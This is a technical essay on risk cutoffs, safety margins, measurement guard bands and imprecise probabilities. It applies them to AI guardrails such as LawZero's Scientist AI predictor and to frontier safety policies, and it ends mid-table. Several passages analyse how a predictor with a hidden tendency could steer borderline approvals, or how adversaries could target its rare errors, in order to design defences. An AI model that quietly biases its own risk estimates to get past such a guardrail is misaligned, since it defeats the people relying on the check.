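# Safety margins, imprecise probabilities and smoothed decision rules around risk thresholds

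## Why a cutoff can turn a small error into a different decision

A risk threshold is the probability of harm at which a decision maker switches from acting to refusing. Doctors apply one when they decide whether to treat a patient, and banks when they approve or decline a card payment. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now designing guardrails that use thresholds to block an action or an answer when its predicted harm is too high. People use thresholds because they turn a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1, into a yes or no. For the same reason, a very small error in the probability can reverse the decision.

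The simplest rule compares an estimate q with a cutoff t, allowing an action when q is below t and refusing it otherwise. The estimate comes from a predictor, which may be a formula, a neural network or a person's judgement. The reference probability p is what a correct calculation from the evidence would give, though it can still mislead if the evidence is poor. The gap between q and p is the distortion. It can come from honest error or from a hidden tendency in the predictor to push estimates in one direction. A decision that the distortion changes is called a steered decision.

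The closer a probability is to the cutoff, the smaller the error needed to change the decision. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, a paper in the journal *Operations Research*, examines a method in which people who are unsure of their probabilities calculate the smallest change to the initial estimate that would make a different option the best one. With two options and a single probability, this change is the distance to t. If t is 1%, an action with p = 0.3% is approved unless the estimate is at least 0.7 percentage points too high. An action with p = 1.001% is approved if the estimate is a little more than 0.001 points too low. If the estimate is exactly at the cutoff, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the decision, which is called knife-edge sensitivity.

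### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Suppose an action brings a benefit B and, with probability p, also causes a harm of size C. Acting then yields B − pC on average, and refusing yields 0. Acting is better when p is below B/C, so the cutoff t is B/C. At the cutoff, the two choices are equally good on average.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades, in a model introduced by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the cutoff as the probability of disease at which a decision maker is indifferent between treating and not treating. That probability is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The formula looks different from B/C because treatment helps only the sick. The cutoff for a risky action changes in the same way if the benefit disappears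 whenever the harm occurs. The expected value of acting is then (1 − p)B − pC, and the cutoff is B/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 100, this gives 0.99% instead of 1%, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters for rare and severe harms.

The second version can be expressed in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 20 to 80, which implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, anyone whose cutoff for refusing is a 1% risk treats a harmful approval as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. Such low cutoffs are ordinary. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to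 decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The weak spot is C. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of loss to profit as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients, so a cutoff derived from it varies too. Some analysts therefore consider a range of cutoffs. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, plots the net benefit of each classifier over thresholds from 5% to 50%. A deployed rule, however, needs a single threshold.

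### Many steered decisions, little lost value

If B = 1 and C = 100, the threshold t is 1%. In this example, 10,000 requests arrive, with reference probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2%. A perfect rule, with q always equal to p, approves the 5,000 requests below 1%. Their average risk is 0.5%, so each is worth 1 − 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 on average, and their total value is 2,500. That total already accounts for the roughly 25 harmful events they cause.

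Now suppose every estimate is 0.02 percentage points too low. A request with p = 1.01% is estimated at 0.99% and passes, as do all the others between 1.00% and 1.02%. There are 100 requests in that band. They bring 100 units of benefit and, because their average risk is 1.01%, 101 units of expected harm. The error therefore changes 100 decisions but reduces expected net benefit by only 1 unit out of 2,500.

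The loss is small because every steered request lies close to the point of indifference. Steering the riskiest request, at 1.02%, loses 0.02 units. Steering the least risky loses almost nothing, and the average loss is 0.01 units. If the distortion doubles, twice as many requests cross the cutoff and the average loss per request doubles, so the total loss quadruples. With 500,000 requests per unit of probability around the cutoff, a distortion d steers 500,000 × d requests and loses 500,000 × C × d²/2, or 25,000,000 × d², units of value.

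| Every estimate too low by | Steered decisions | Value lost | Share of the 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 100 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 points | 500 | 25 | 1% |
| 0.2 points | 1,000 | 100 | 4% |
| 1 point | 5,000 | 2,500 | 100% |

In the last row, every request passes and the harm cancels the whole benefit. Estimates that are too high give the same figures, but the mistake is refusing good requests rather than approving bad ones.

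The same arithmetic applies in psychology experiments that pay people for correct answers. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argued that the peaks of expected value in such tasks are "inevitably quite flat". In the yes-no decision they worked through, someone who sets their personal cutoff slightly wrong earns almost as much as someone who sets it right. Small distortions at a correctly derived cutoff are therefore not much of a problem for a designer who cares only about total value.

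### When the small loss is no comfort

The square law holds only if t is a real point of indifference. Often t is a limit set by a regulator, a contract or custom. In the treatment of blood clots, for example, Djulbegovic and his co-authors note that many guidelines class a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low, and that it is unclear how those figures were calculated. Suppose the cutoff in the earlier example stays at 1% but a harmful event actually causes a loss of 200 units. The true point of indifference is then 0.5%, each of the 100 steered approvals loses about 1 unit, and the total loss is 102 instead of 1. The loss now grows in proportion to the distortion, at least while the distortion is small.

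The extra approvals can also increase total value while breaking the limit. If a harmful event removes only 50 units of value, the 100 extra approvals add about 50 units overall. Whoever set the limit may have had reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as a duty to the people who bear the harm, and total value is then the wrong measure for detecting the breach. Some of this applies even where t is correct. The loss of 1 unit is a net figure that includes one more harmful event, on top of 25, for people who may have had no share in the benefit.

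Distorted estimates are also a problem when someone gains from steering the decisions. If each of the 100 approvals is worth something to an outsider, the outsider's gain is proportional to the distortion, while the operator's loss is proportional to its square. Halving the distortion leaves the outsider with half the gain but the operator with only a quarter of the loss, so an operator who monitors total value is least likely to catch the smallest manipulations. A distortion can also be limited to requests that serve one purpose. If the estimates are low for only ten such requests among the 100 borderline ones, the expected loss is about a tenth of a unit.

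The last assumption is that cases are evenly spread. It fails when applicants, or AI agents, revise their proposals to get as close to the limit as they can. If 2,000 of the 10,000 requests lay between 1.00% and 1.02%, the same distortion would steer all 2,000 and lose about 20 units. If every request had p = 1.001%, a distortion of only 0.002 points would approve them all. With the original distortion, the loss per steered decision still cannot exceed C × d, or 0.02 units, so the total cannot exceed 200. This bound grows in proportion to d, whereas the loss with evenly spread cases grows in proportion to d².

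More generally, suppose the share of cases within a distance x of the cutoff is at most a constant times x^α. Then the loss from a distortion of size d is at most a constant times d^(1+α). This bound is proportional to d² when cases are spread evenly (α = 1), but only to d when α = 0, which allows any amount of crowding near the cutoff. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) uses an exponent of this kind to study rules that compare an estimated probability with one half. A general inequality relating estimation error to decision loss is sharp enough when α = 0, but too pessimistic when cases thin out near the threshold. The harm a sharp cutoff can do therefore depends on how many cases lie close to it, which a designer can measure only approximately because p itself is unknown.

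### A guardrail that relies on a trained predictor

Among AI proposals, these questions come up most directly in Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. The network's training target is a posterior, the probabilities you get by updating a starting distribution (the prior) on the data by Bayes' rule. Here p is that posterior and q is the network's output.

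Two features of the design are meant to prevent dishonest distortion. The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people write without treating it as true. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens in the world after it is released. Separate code around the predictor takes any actions and contains the guardrail.

The guardrail uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about −4.60 at 1% and −6.91 at 0.1%. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and the probability if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm with release exceed the log-odds without release by at least a threshold α (a different quantity from the exponent above).

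The difference in log-odds measures a relative rise in risk. Going from one in a million to two in a million counts the same as going from 0.1% to 0.2%, about 0.69 in both cases, although the second step adds a thousand times as much probability. If the risk from withholding is a steady 0.1%, then α = 2.31 makes the rule equivalent to a fixed 1% cutoff for releasing. A distortion of 0.02 percentage points near 1% becomes a shift of about 0.02 in log-odds. Unlike a fixed cutoff, the rule subtracts two estimates, so an error that shifts both log-odds equally cancels out, but a predictor could change the decision by overstating the risk of withholding as well as by understating the risk of answering. The comparison also presumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

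They argue that with enough computation, the predictor's estimate q approaches the posterior probability p, and the predictor can then answer correctly whether p lies below a given threshold, "except for the knife-edge case" where p equals the threshold. If p differs from the threshold by any fixed amount, the error eventually becomes smaller than that amount and q settles on the correct side. But if p equals the threshold, q can land on either side however small the error gets. With finite computation, the exception widens from a single point to a band around the threshold, for which they prescribe a conservative margin.

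The safety argument in the same paper concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries, rather than in one borderline answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among all those with a similar training loss, and that training does not favour them. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of one in a hundred, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

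A false approval far from the threshold requires a large error, which training has some chance of penalizing. Close to the threshold, a small error is enough, so this argument has to rely almost entirely on coordinated patterns of error being rare. The argument also doesn't cover single honest mistakes, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) places outside its scope, and one such mistake can flip a borderline decision. There is little practical experience to settle the matter yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

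### Why the jump has to be somewhere

It is tempting to think that a cleverer rule would have no knife edge. For a deterministic rule with two outcomes this is impossible, unless the rule always gives the same one. Suppose it allows the action at one estimate and refuses it at another. Try the estimate halfway between them. Whatever the result, one of the two halves still has an approval at one end and a refusal at the other. Keep that half and repeat. After twenty rounds the two ends are less than a millionth of the original distance apart, and the decisions at the two ends still differ. The halving closes in on a point with both outcomes arbitrarily near it. Nothing here depends on how the rule works inside, so a neural network or a committee has such a point just as the formula q < t does. (In software the halving stops at two neighbouring numbers, since a computer stores an estimate to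 a fixed number of digits.)

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) applies the same continuity argument to physical devices and states that no mechanism can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The name recalls the philosopher Jean Buridan's donkey, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport's version assumes only that the donkey's position after an hour depends continuously on where it started. A donkey that starts at either bale is still at that bale an hour later, so by continuity some starting points in between must leave it at neither. The same holds for a day or a week.

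This result concerns how long a decision takes, and it does not imply that a software guardrail will freeze. Comparing two stored numbers takes a fixed number of steps because, as Lamport explains, the voltages in a memory register lie in two separate ranges. The difficulty arises when a computer has to read a signal that may be changing as it is read. A mathematical rule can jump from one output to another at the cutoff, but a physical mechanism has to change continuously and can be slow to settle when its input is close to the cutoff.

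Lamport's replies to common proposals for avoiding the problem apply fairly well to guardrails. A default, such as having a driver stop at a railway crossing when he cannot decide whether there is time to cross, still requires the driver to decide whether he can decide. Similarly, sending borderline requests to a human reviewer gives a guardrail two cutoffs instead of one, between approval and review and between review and refusal. Lamport's answer to the other common proposal, adding noise, is that random vibration makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but the donkey can still starve by accident. Drawing lots near the cutoff helps a guardrail more than it helps the donkey, since the *chance* of approval can now change smoothly with the estimate, but each draw still ends in approval or refusal.

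Always waiting for the train would remove the decision, but Lamport calls this impossible in practice because no driver will wait an hour for one. Refusing all 10,000 requests in the example earns 0. Approving them all also earns 0, because 100 expected harmful events at 100 units each offset the 10,000 units of benefit. All of the 2,500 units come from treating some requests differently from others, which requires a boundary between them.

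Lamport does allow giving up discreteness or taking more time. A driver who is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and can brake will never hit it, but has a small chance of sitting in front of it for a long time. Computer designers let a few more instructions pass before relying on the result, and with proper circuit design the chance of failure falls exponentially with the extra time.

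A guardrail designer has somewhat more room, because the jump can go where it does less damage, or can take a different form:

- Move the jump. A margin places it a set distance below t, so that a harmful approval takes a larger distortion, and useful requests just below the cutoff pay for it. Sets of probabilities and worst-case bounds also move it, by an amount that depends on how much the evidence leaves open.
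- Add memory. With one threshold for starting and another for stopping, a small wobble in the estimate no longer switches an activity on and off.
- Randomize, so that the chance of approval falls gradually as the estimate rises.
- Add outcomes between yes and no, such as review, delay or a restricted version of the service. There are then more edges, and less may hang on each.

These methods all apply to one request at a time. Even the perfect rule in the example allows 25 expected harmful events per 10,000 requests, or 2,500 per million similar requests. Keeping that total down requires a separate limit on the combined risk of all approvals.

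## Margins below the cutoff

The simplest way to move the jump is to keep the cutoff t but allow an action only if its estimate q is below t − m, where m is the margin. If t is 1% and m is 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail allows actions with estimates below 0.8% and refuses the rest.

With a margin of m, every allowed action has a reference probability below the cutoff as long as no estimate is too low by more than m. Under that assumption, p ≤ q + m for every action. An allowed action also has q < t − m, so p ≤ q + m < t.

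The proof doesn't depend on where the distortion comes from or how many cases lie near the cutoff. It covers both honest errors and hidden tendencies, and ten thousand coordinated errors as well as a single one. In the earlier example, an action with p = 1.001% could be approved if the estimate was just over 0.001 percentage points too low. With the margin, the estimate has to be more than 0.201 percentage points too low, about two hundred times as much.

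### The jump at the new limit

The rule still switches abruptly from approval to refusal, now at 0.8%, but the choice matters less there. When distortions stay within 0.2 percentage points, an action with an estimate of 0.8% has a reference probability between 0.6% and 1.0%. Approving an action with a slightly lower estimate would respect the limit, and a refusal never breaks it. Refusing can still lose value, however. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100, turning down a request with p = 0.8% forgoes 0.2 units.

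A margin lowers the range in which distortions can decide the outcome, but doesn't narrow it. Distortions of up to 0.2 percentage points in either direction can decide the outcome for any action with p between 0.8% and 1.2% without the margin, and between 0.6% and 1.0% with it, so the upper end of the range is now at the cutoff. In general, the guardrail passes every action with p below t − 2m and refuses every action with p at or above t. Between those values, the distortion can decide the outcome.

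A margin below the cutoff doesn't protect good actions from being wrongly blocked, because the rule treats refusal as harmless. If a predictor overstated the risk of one company's requests by 0.2 percentage points, the rule would block all of them with a true risk above 0.6%, while a competitor's requests passed up to 0.8%. If refusing is also dangerous, as when a system withholds a medical warning, a margin on one side increases that danger. Protecting against both wrong approvals and wrong refusals requires a third outcome, such as the "retest" result in one of the examples in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation service for laboratories.

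### Guard bands in measurement

Factories and testing laboratories have used margins of this kind for decades. An inspector has to decide from an imperfect measurement whether a part meets a specification. The standard guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes between a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value of a property, and an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The distance between them is the guard band, w. For a guardrail, the tolerance limit is t, the acceptance limit is t − m and the guard band is m.

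Under simple acceptance, the acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit. Guarded acceptance puts the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, so that an item that passes very probably conforms. Guarded rejection puts it outside, for cases where people want clear evidence before acting against someone. The guide's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h, which police enforce with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the speed it shows. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. This rule gives drivers the benefit of the doubt, whereas a guardrail with a margin gives it to the people whom an action might harm.

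Measurement errors usually have no fixed maximum, so metrologists replace the certainty in the proof above with a probability. The standard uncertainty u is the standard deviation of the values that the true quantity might have, given the measurement. The expanded uncertainty U is usually 2u, and the true value has about a 95% probability of lying within U of the measured value. If the possible true values follow a normal distribution, an item measured at y has a probability of 1 − Φ((T − y)/u) of exceeding an upper tolerance limit T, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

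With no guard band, an item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being out of tolerance. With a band of one expanded uncertainty, the worst item that can pass has a measured value of T − 2u, and its chance is 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3%. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of accreditation bodies, lists upper bounds for several widths:

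| Guard band | Chance that an accepted item is out of tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | up to 50% |
| 0.83U | under 5% |
| U | under 2.5% |
| 1.5U | under 0.16% |
| 3U | under one in a million |

The default band in ISO 14253-1, an important standard for the dimensions of manufactured parts, has shrunk. It was one full U when OIML published its guide. *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* (Shakarji and Phillips) discusses a proposal to give up that universal band, and ILAC lists the standard's 2017 edition at 0.83U. No formula determines the right width. Phillips and Krystek (2014) write in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* that evaluating the uncertainty is a technical matter, but choosing a decision rule is a business decision about costs.

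Accepting a bad item hurts the consumer and rejecting a good one hurts the producer, so the probabilities of these errors are called consumer's risk and producer's risk. In one of OIML's worked examples, a supplier makes 1,500-ohm resistors with a tolerance of 0.2 ohms either way. Their resistance varies with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% are out of tolerance. The supplier tests them with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms and accepts those that measure within 0.18 ohms of the nominal value, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohms, or a quarter of U.

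Out of 100 resistors, 90 conform. The test passes 83 of these and rejects 7. Of the 10 bad ones, it rejects 9 and passes 1. Customers receive 84 resistors, of which about 1% are bad, down from 10% without testing. The supplier throws away 16, and 7 of those (44%) were fine.

Testing without a guard band provides most of the improvement. With the same figures, it would pass about 2 bad resistors in 100 and reject about 4 good ones. Adding the band stops roughly one more bad resistor and rejects about three more good ones.

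In another example in the guide, the margin rejects more good items. Ball bearings may wobble by at most 2 micrometres, the test has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres, and 4.2% of the bearings made exceed the limit. The manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass. An acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres achieves this, with a producer's risk of about 7.5%. By the guide's own definition, this means that 75 of every 1,000 bearings made are good but rejected, although its text describes the figure as 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection. About 116 of every 1,000 bearings made fail, so nearly two-thirds of the rejects are good.

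Moving the acceptance limit always reduces one risk at the expense of the other, but a more accurate instrument can reduce both. For a production process with simple acceptance, OIML calculates that cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth reduces producer's risk from about 1.5% to 0.07% and consumer's risk from about 0.1% to 0.04%. Similarly, a more accurate predictor lets the designer of a guardrail shrink the margin without weakening the protection.

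These figures are averages over a whole production line. ILAC warns that a rule can hold average false acceptance to 2% and still pass an item that has a close to 50% chance of being out of tolerance. Likewise, when an operator sets a margin by the average rate of bad approvals, that rate can be low even though the approvals nearest the limit are almost as likely to be bad as good.

Two of the guide's assumptions don't carry over to a trained predictor. OIML assumes that measurements are already corrected for all known significant systematic errors, so only scatter around the true value remains. A predictor's hidden tendency to underestimate harm is an uncorrected systematic error. If an instrument reads low by U, a guard band of U only cancels the bias, and an item at the acceptance limit is again as likely as not to be out of tolerance. Laboratories can also find the size of their errors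 by remeasuring a sample with a much better instrument, but no better instrument exists for p, so the designer of a guardrail has to get m from somewhere else.

### A margin for a trained predictor

Bengio and colleagues take the margin from the predictor's approximation error. Their Claim 4.18 concerns decisions about whether a posterior probability p lies between l and h. Suppose the predictor's estimate q is within δ of p with probability greater than 1 − β across queries. Then, with at least that probability, q lying between l + δ and h − δ implies that p lies between l and h. A guardrail needs only the upper limit, and setting h = t and m = δ gives the margin rule again. On their account, computing power controls δ, and β tends to zero as computing power grows, so a better-trained predictor could use a thinner margin.

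The guarantee at the start of this section needs the error bound to hold for every allowed action, but the claim provides it only for most queries, "with probability greater than 1 − β". Because β is a share of all queries, the exceptions can be concentrated among those that the guardrail should refuse. If β is 0.5% and 1% of queries have p at or above the cutoff, the exceptions include half of the queries that should be refused in the worst case.

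Bengio and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive in use. They acknowledge that after finite training it may be overconfident on some rare queries, and that safety-critical uses may call for extra caution. But "rare" here means rare among the queries that people or programs actually send. Someone who searches for requests whose risks the predictor underestimates can make these errors common by changing the mix of queries.

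How many exceptions could there be? The training loss gives an upper bound, because Bengio and colleagues require it to be a weighted average over queries. Suppose the predictor trains on log loss, a common choice, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever turned out to be true. The unit is the nat. If the correct probability is p and the predictor reports q, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by

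p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This excess is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so accurate estimates on other queries cannot cancel it. For a small distortion d, the excess is roughly d²/(2p(1 − p)).

When p = 1% and q = 0.8%, a request at the cutoff just slips past a margin of 0.2 points. The approximation gives an excess loss of 0.0002 nats, and the exact formula gives 0.00023. If the average excess loss over all queries is one millionth of a nat, a distortion of this size can affect at most about one query in 230. Out of 10,000 requests at the cutoff, up to 43 could get through.

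A limit of a millionth of a nat on excess log loss is already demanding. At p = 1%, even a perfect predictor has an expected log loss of 0.056 nats, because nobody can know in advance which requests will end in harm. The permitted excess is about 1/56,000 of that loss.

Without a margin, the training loss would offer almost no protection. Moving an estimate from just above 1% to just below it takes a distortion of perhaps 0.002 percentage points, which adds about 0.00000002 nats of loss. An average excess loss of a millionth of a nat would be more than enough to allow this on every query. With a margin, the excess loss needed to steer an approval grows roughly with the square of the margin's width, so a low average loss can limit the number of steered approvals.

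The half a percent is also a share of all queries in the training average, most of which may have nothing to do with safety. Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant queries to have a non-negligible weight but do not specify a number. If that weight were 1% and all the excess loss fell on those queries, the same distortion could affect 43% of them. A designer who uses this argument should therefore measure the loss on safety queries separately.

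Checking a risk estimate against observed harm is slow. Among 10,000 requests with a true risk of 1%, about 100 end in harm, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the risk were 0.8%, the expected number would be 80. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 10,000 known outcomes, and nobody would want to collect that many for severe harms.

One of the paper's definitions has a wider margin. Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure of "epistemic caution" when the predictor's estimate is below half of some small level while the posterior p is above that level. At a level of 1%, this means an estimate under 0.5% when p is over 1%. Each such error adds at least 0.0019 nats of excess loss, so an average excess of a millionth of a nat allows it on only about 0.05% of queries.

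The margin must be on the same scale as the error bound. A margin of 0.2 percentage points is 0.23 in log-odds below a cutoff of 1%, but only 0.02 below a cutoff of 10%. The Scientist AI guardrail works in log-odds, and its designers say to choose its threshold α conservatively to allow for estimation error. The rule subtracts one estimate from another, so if each log-odds value can be off by e in either direction, the difference can be off by 2e. The designer then has to lower α by 2e to get the full guarantee.

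### What the margin costs

In the running example, a perfect rule with a 1% cutoff approves 5,000 of the 10,000 requests, for a total value of 2,500 units. If the estimates are accurate and the designer still adds a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail refuses the 1,000 requests between 0.8% and 1.0%, a fifth of the acceptable ones. Their average risk is 0.9%, so their average value is only 0.1 units, and refusing them loses 100 units, or 4% of the total.

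As before, the loss is small because these requests lie close to the point of indifference. If the cutoff is instead a regulator's limit, and every approval below it is equally valuable, refusing a fifth of the requests loses a fifth of the value. The table compares these losses of value with the protection calculated above, for requests with p = 1% and an average excess loss of a millionth of a nat.

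| Margin | Acceptable requests refused | Value lost if 1% is the point of indifference | Value lost if approvals are equally valuable | Largest share of queries that could slip past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 500 of 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 points | 1,000 of 5,000 | 4% | 20% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 points | 2,500 of 5,000 | 25% | 50% | 0.05% |

The value of a margin depends on whether the estimates are too low or too high. If every estimate is 0.2 points too low, a guardrail with a 0.2-point margin approves exactly the right 5,000 requests and loses nothing, while one without a margin also approves 1,000 bad requests and loses 100 units. If every estimate is 0.2 points too high, the guardrail with the margin approves only requests whose true risk is below 0.6%. It refuses 2,000 good requests and loses 400 units, compared with 100 without the margin.

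If the two cases are equally likely, the average loss is 200 units with the margin and 100 without it. So a designer who cares only about total value, and has no reason to expect errors in one direction, should not use a margin. The case for a margin is that a limit has to hold, that the formula undercounts some harm, or that the estimates may be biased downward.

Applicants who know the rule can change these figures. Those whose proposals fall between 0.8% and 1.0% will revise them until they pass, if they can make them a little safer. The margin then causes fewer refusals and somewhat reduces the actual risk. But the revised proposals may cluster just below 0.8%, where a slight overestimate of their risk would lead to all of them being refused.

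Margins are harder to use with very low cutoffs. If the margin m is as large as the cutoff t, nothing passes, so a margin of 0.2 percentage points is useless for a cutoff of 0.1%. OIML describes a similar problem for parts with both an upper and a lower limit. When the standard uncertainty is a quarter of the width of the permitted range, only measurements in about the middle tenth of the range establish conformity with 95% confidence. For rare catastrophes, where a tolerable probability might be one in a million, a useful margin requires estimates accurate to a fraction of one in a million. A margin in log-odds avoids refusing everything but requires high relative accuracy, which may be no easier to establish.

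A designer could let the margin grow when several estimates disagree, or keep it fixed. Anti-doping laboratories use a fixed margin. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency bases this guard band on a maximum permitted uncertainty, so all laboratories use the same band whatever their own precision. A fixed margin is attractive for guardrails too, because if the margin depended on the uncertainty the predictor reported, a predictor with a hidden tendency could shrink it by reporting low uncertainty.

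ILAC expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before measurement, because the same item can pass with a narrow band and fail with a wide one. An operator who chose m after seeing the estimate could approve anything with q below t, as if there were no margin.

### Margins in AI rules and company policies

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for safety margins, though in much looser terms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the chapter decide how much risk is acceptable, normally by defining tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must apply these criteria with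 a safety margin, and may proceed with a model only if the risks are then judged acceptable.

The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for several kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers sometimes fail to draw out everything a model can do, and similar assessments may have a poor record.
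- Safeguards may not work as well as expected, because people get around them or switch them off.

Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report detailing the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin. It also lets developers express a risk as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", from which a numerical margin can't be subtracted. The margin has to cover more than a guard band does in metrology, because a guard band covers only the error in a measurement when it is made, while this margin also has to cover later changes. The reference to the record of similar assessments is the closest equivalent to a standard uncertainty. A developer could compare past assessments with how its models later behaved, estimate the typical error, and use that to set a margin.

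AI companies' safety policies generally don't define risk limits precisely enough to set a margin below them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

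The problem remains in more recent versions, at least for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading companies' wording. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, because the company dropped a category that an earlier version had left unresolved. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale".

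OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels. For example, a model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Neither threshold includes a numerical buffer. The "High" level may serve as a buffer in practice, if OpenAI strengthens its safeguards there and a model passes through that level on the way to "Critical". The amount of warning depends on how quickly models progress from "High" to "Critical".

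Anterola and colleagues propose translating such wording into expected harm per year, by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. That would put the limit and the estimate on one scale, so a margin would have a definite size, though it would be wide. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the estimated harm from a model rises in proportion to that figure, a developer who wanted to allow for the upper end of the interval would have to keep its estimate below half the limit. The margin would also have to cover uncertainty in the other inputs, including how much each way of releasing a model changes the danger, which are for now the researchers' own illustrative guesses.

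## Sets of probabilities in place of a single estimate

A fixed margin treats all estimates as equally uncertain, even though a predictor may have been trained on thousands of cases like one request and almost none like another. An alternative is to give each request a range of probabilities whose width depends on the evidence, and to base the decision on the whole range.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, contrasts two kinds of evidence. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, you should be very close to 83% confident of heads on the next toss. Now suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The probability that the next object is toothpaste might be 18%, 54% or 91%, and nothing you know favours one of these figures. Elga thinks a rational person should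 settle on a single number anyway. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley disagreed. Levi wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that declining to give a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also notes that evidence can fix the probabilities of two events without fixing the probability that both happen. Suppose an action causes harm only if a filter and a human check both fail, and each fails 5% of the time. The probability of harm is 0.25% if the failures are independent, 5% if they always happen together, and 0 if they never do. Whether the risk is below a 1% cutoff therefore depends on how the failures are related, and a guardrail that reports 0.25% is treating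 them as independent.

A credal set contains every probability distribution that the evidence leaves open. The lower probability of an event is its lowest probability under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is its highest. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing red is exactly one third, while blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of two thirds. Yellow has the same range as blue, but their probabilities add up to two thirds in every distribution, which the separate ranges don't show. When new evidence arrives, the usual method is to update each distribution by Bayes' rule.

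### Five rules for choosing

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares five decision rules on one example, a choice among six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%.

- Gamma-maximin chooses the option with the best worst-case expected gain. (Gamma is a common name for the credal set.)
- Gamma-maximax chooses the option with the best best-case expected gain.
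- Interval dominance rejects an option if its best case is below another option's worst case.
- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected gain at every probability in the set.
- E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, keeps an option only if it is the best of all at some probability in the set.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Range of expected gain | Rules that permit it |
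|---|---|---|---|---|
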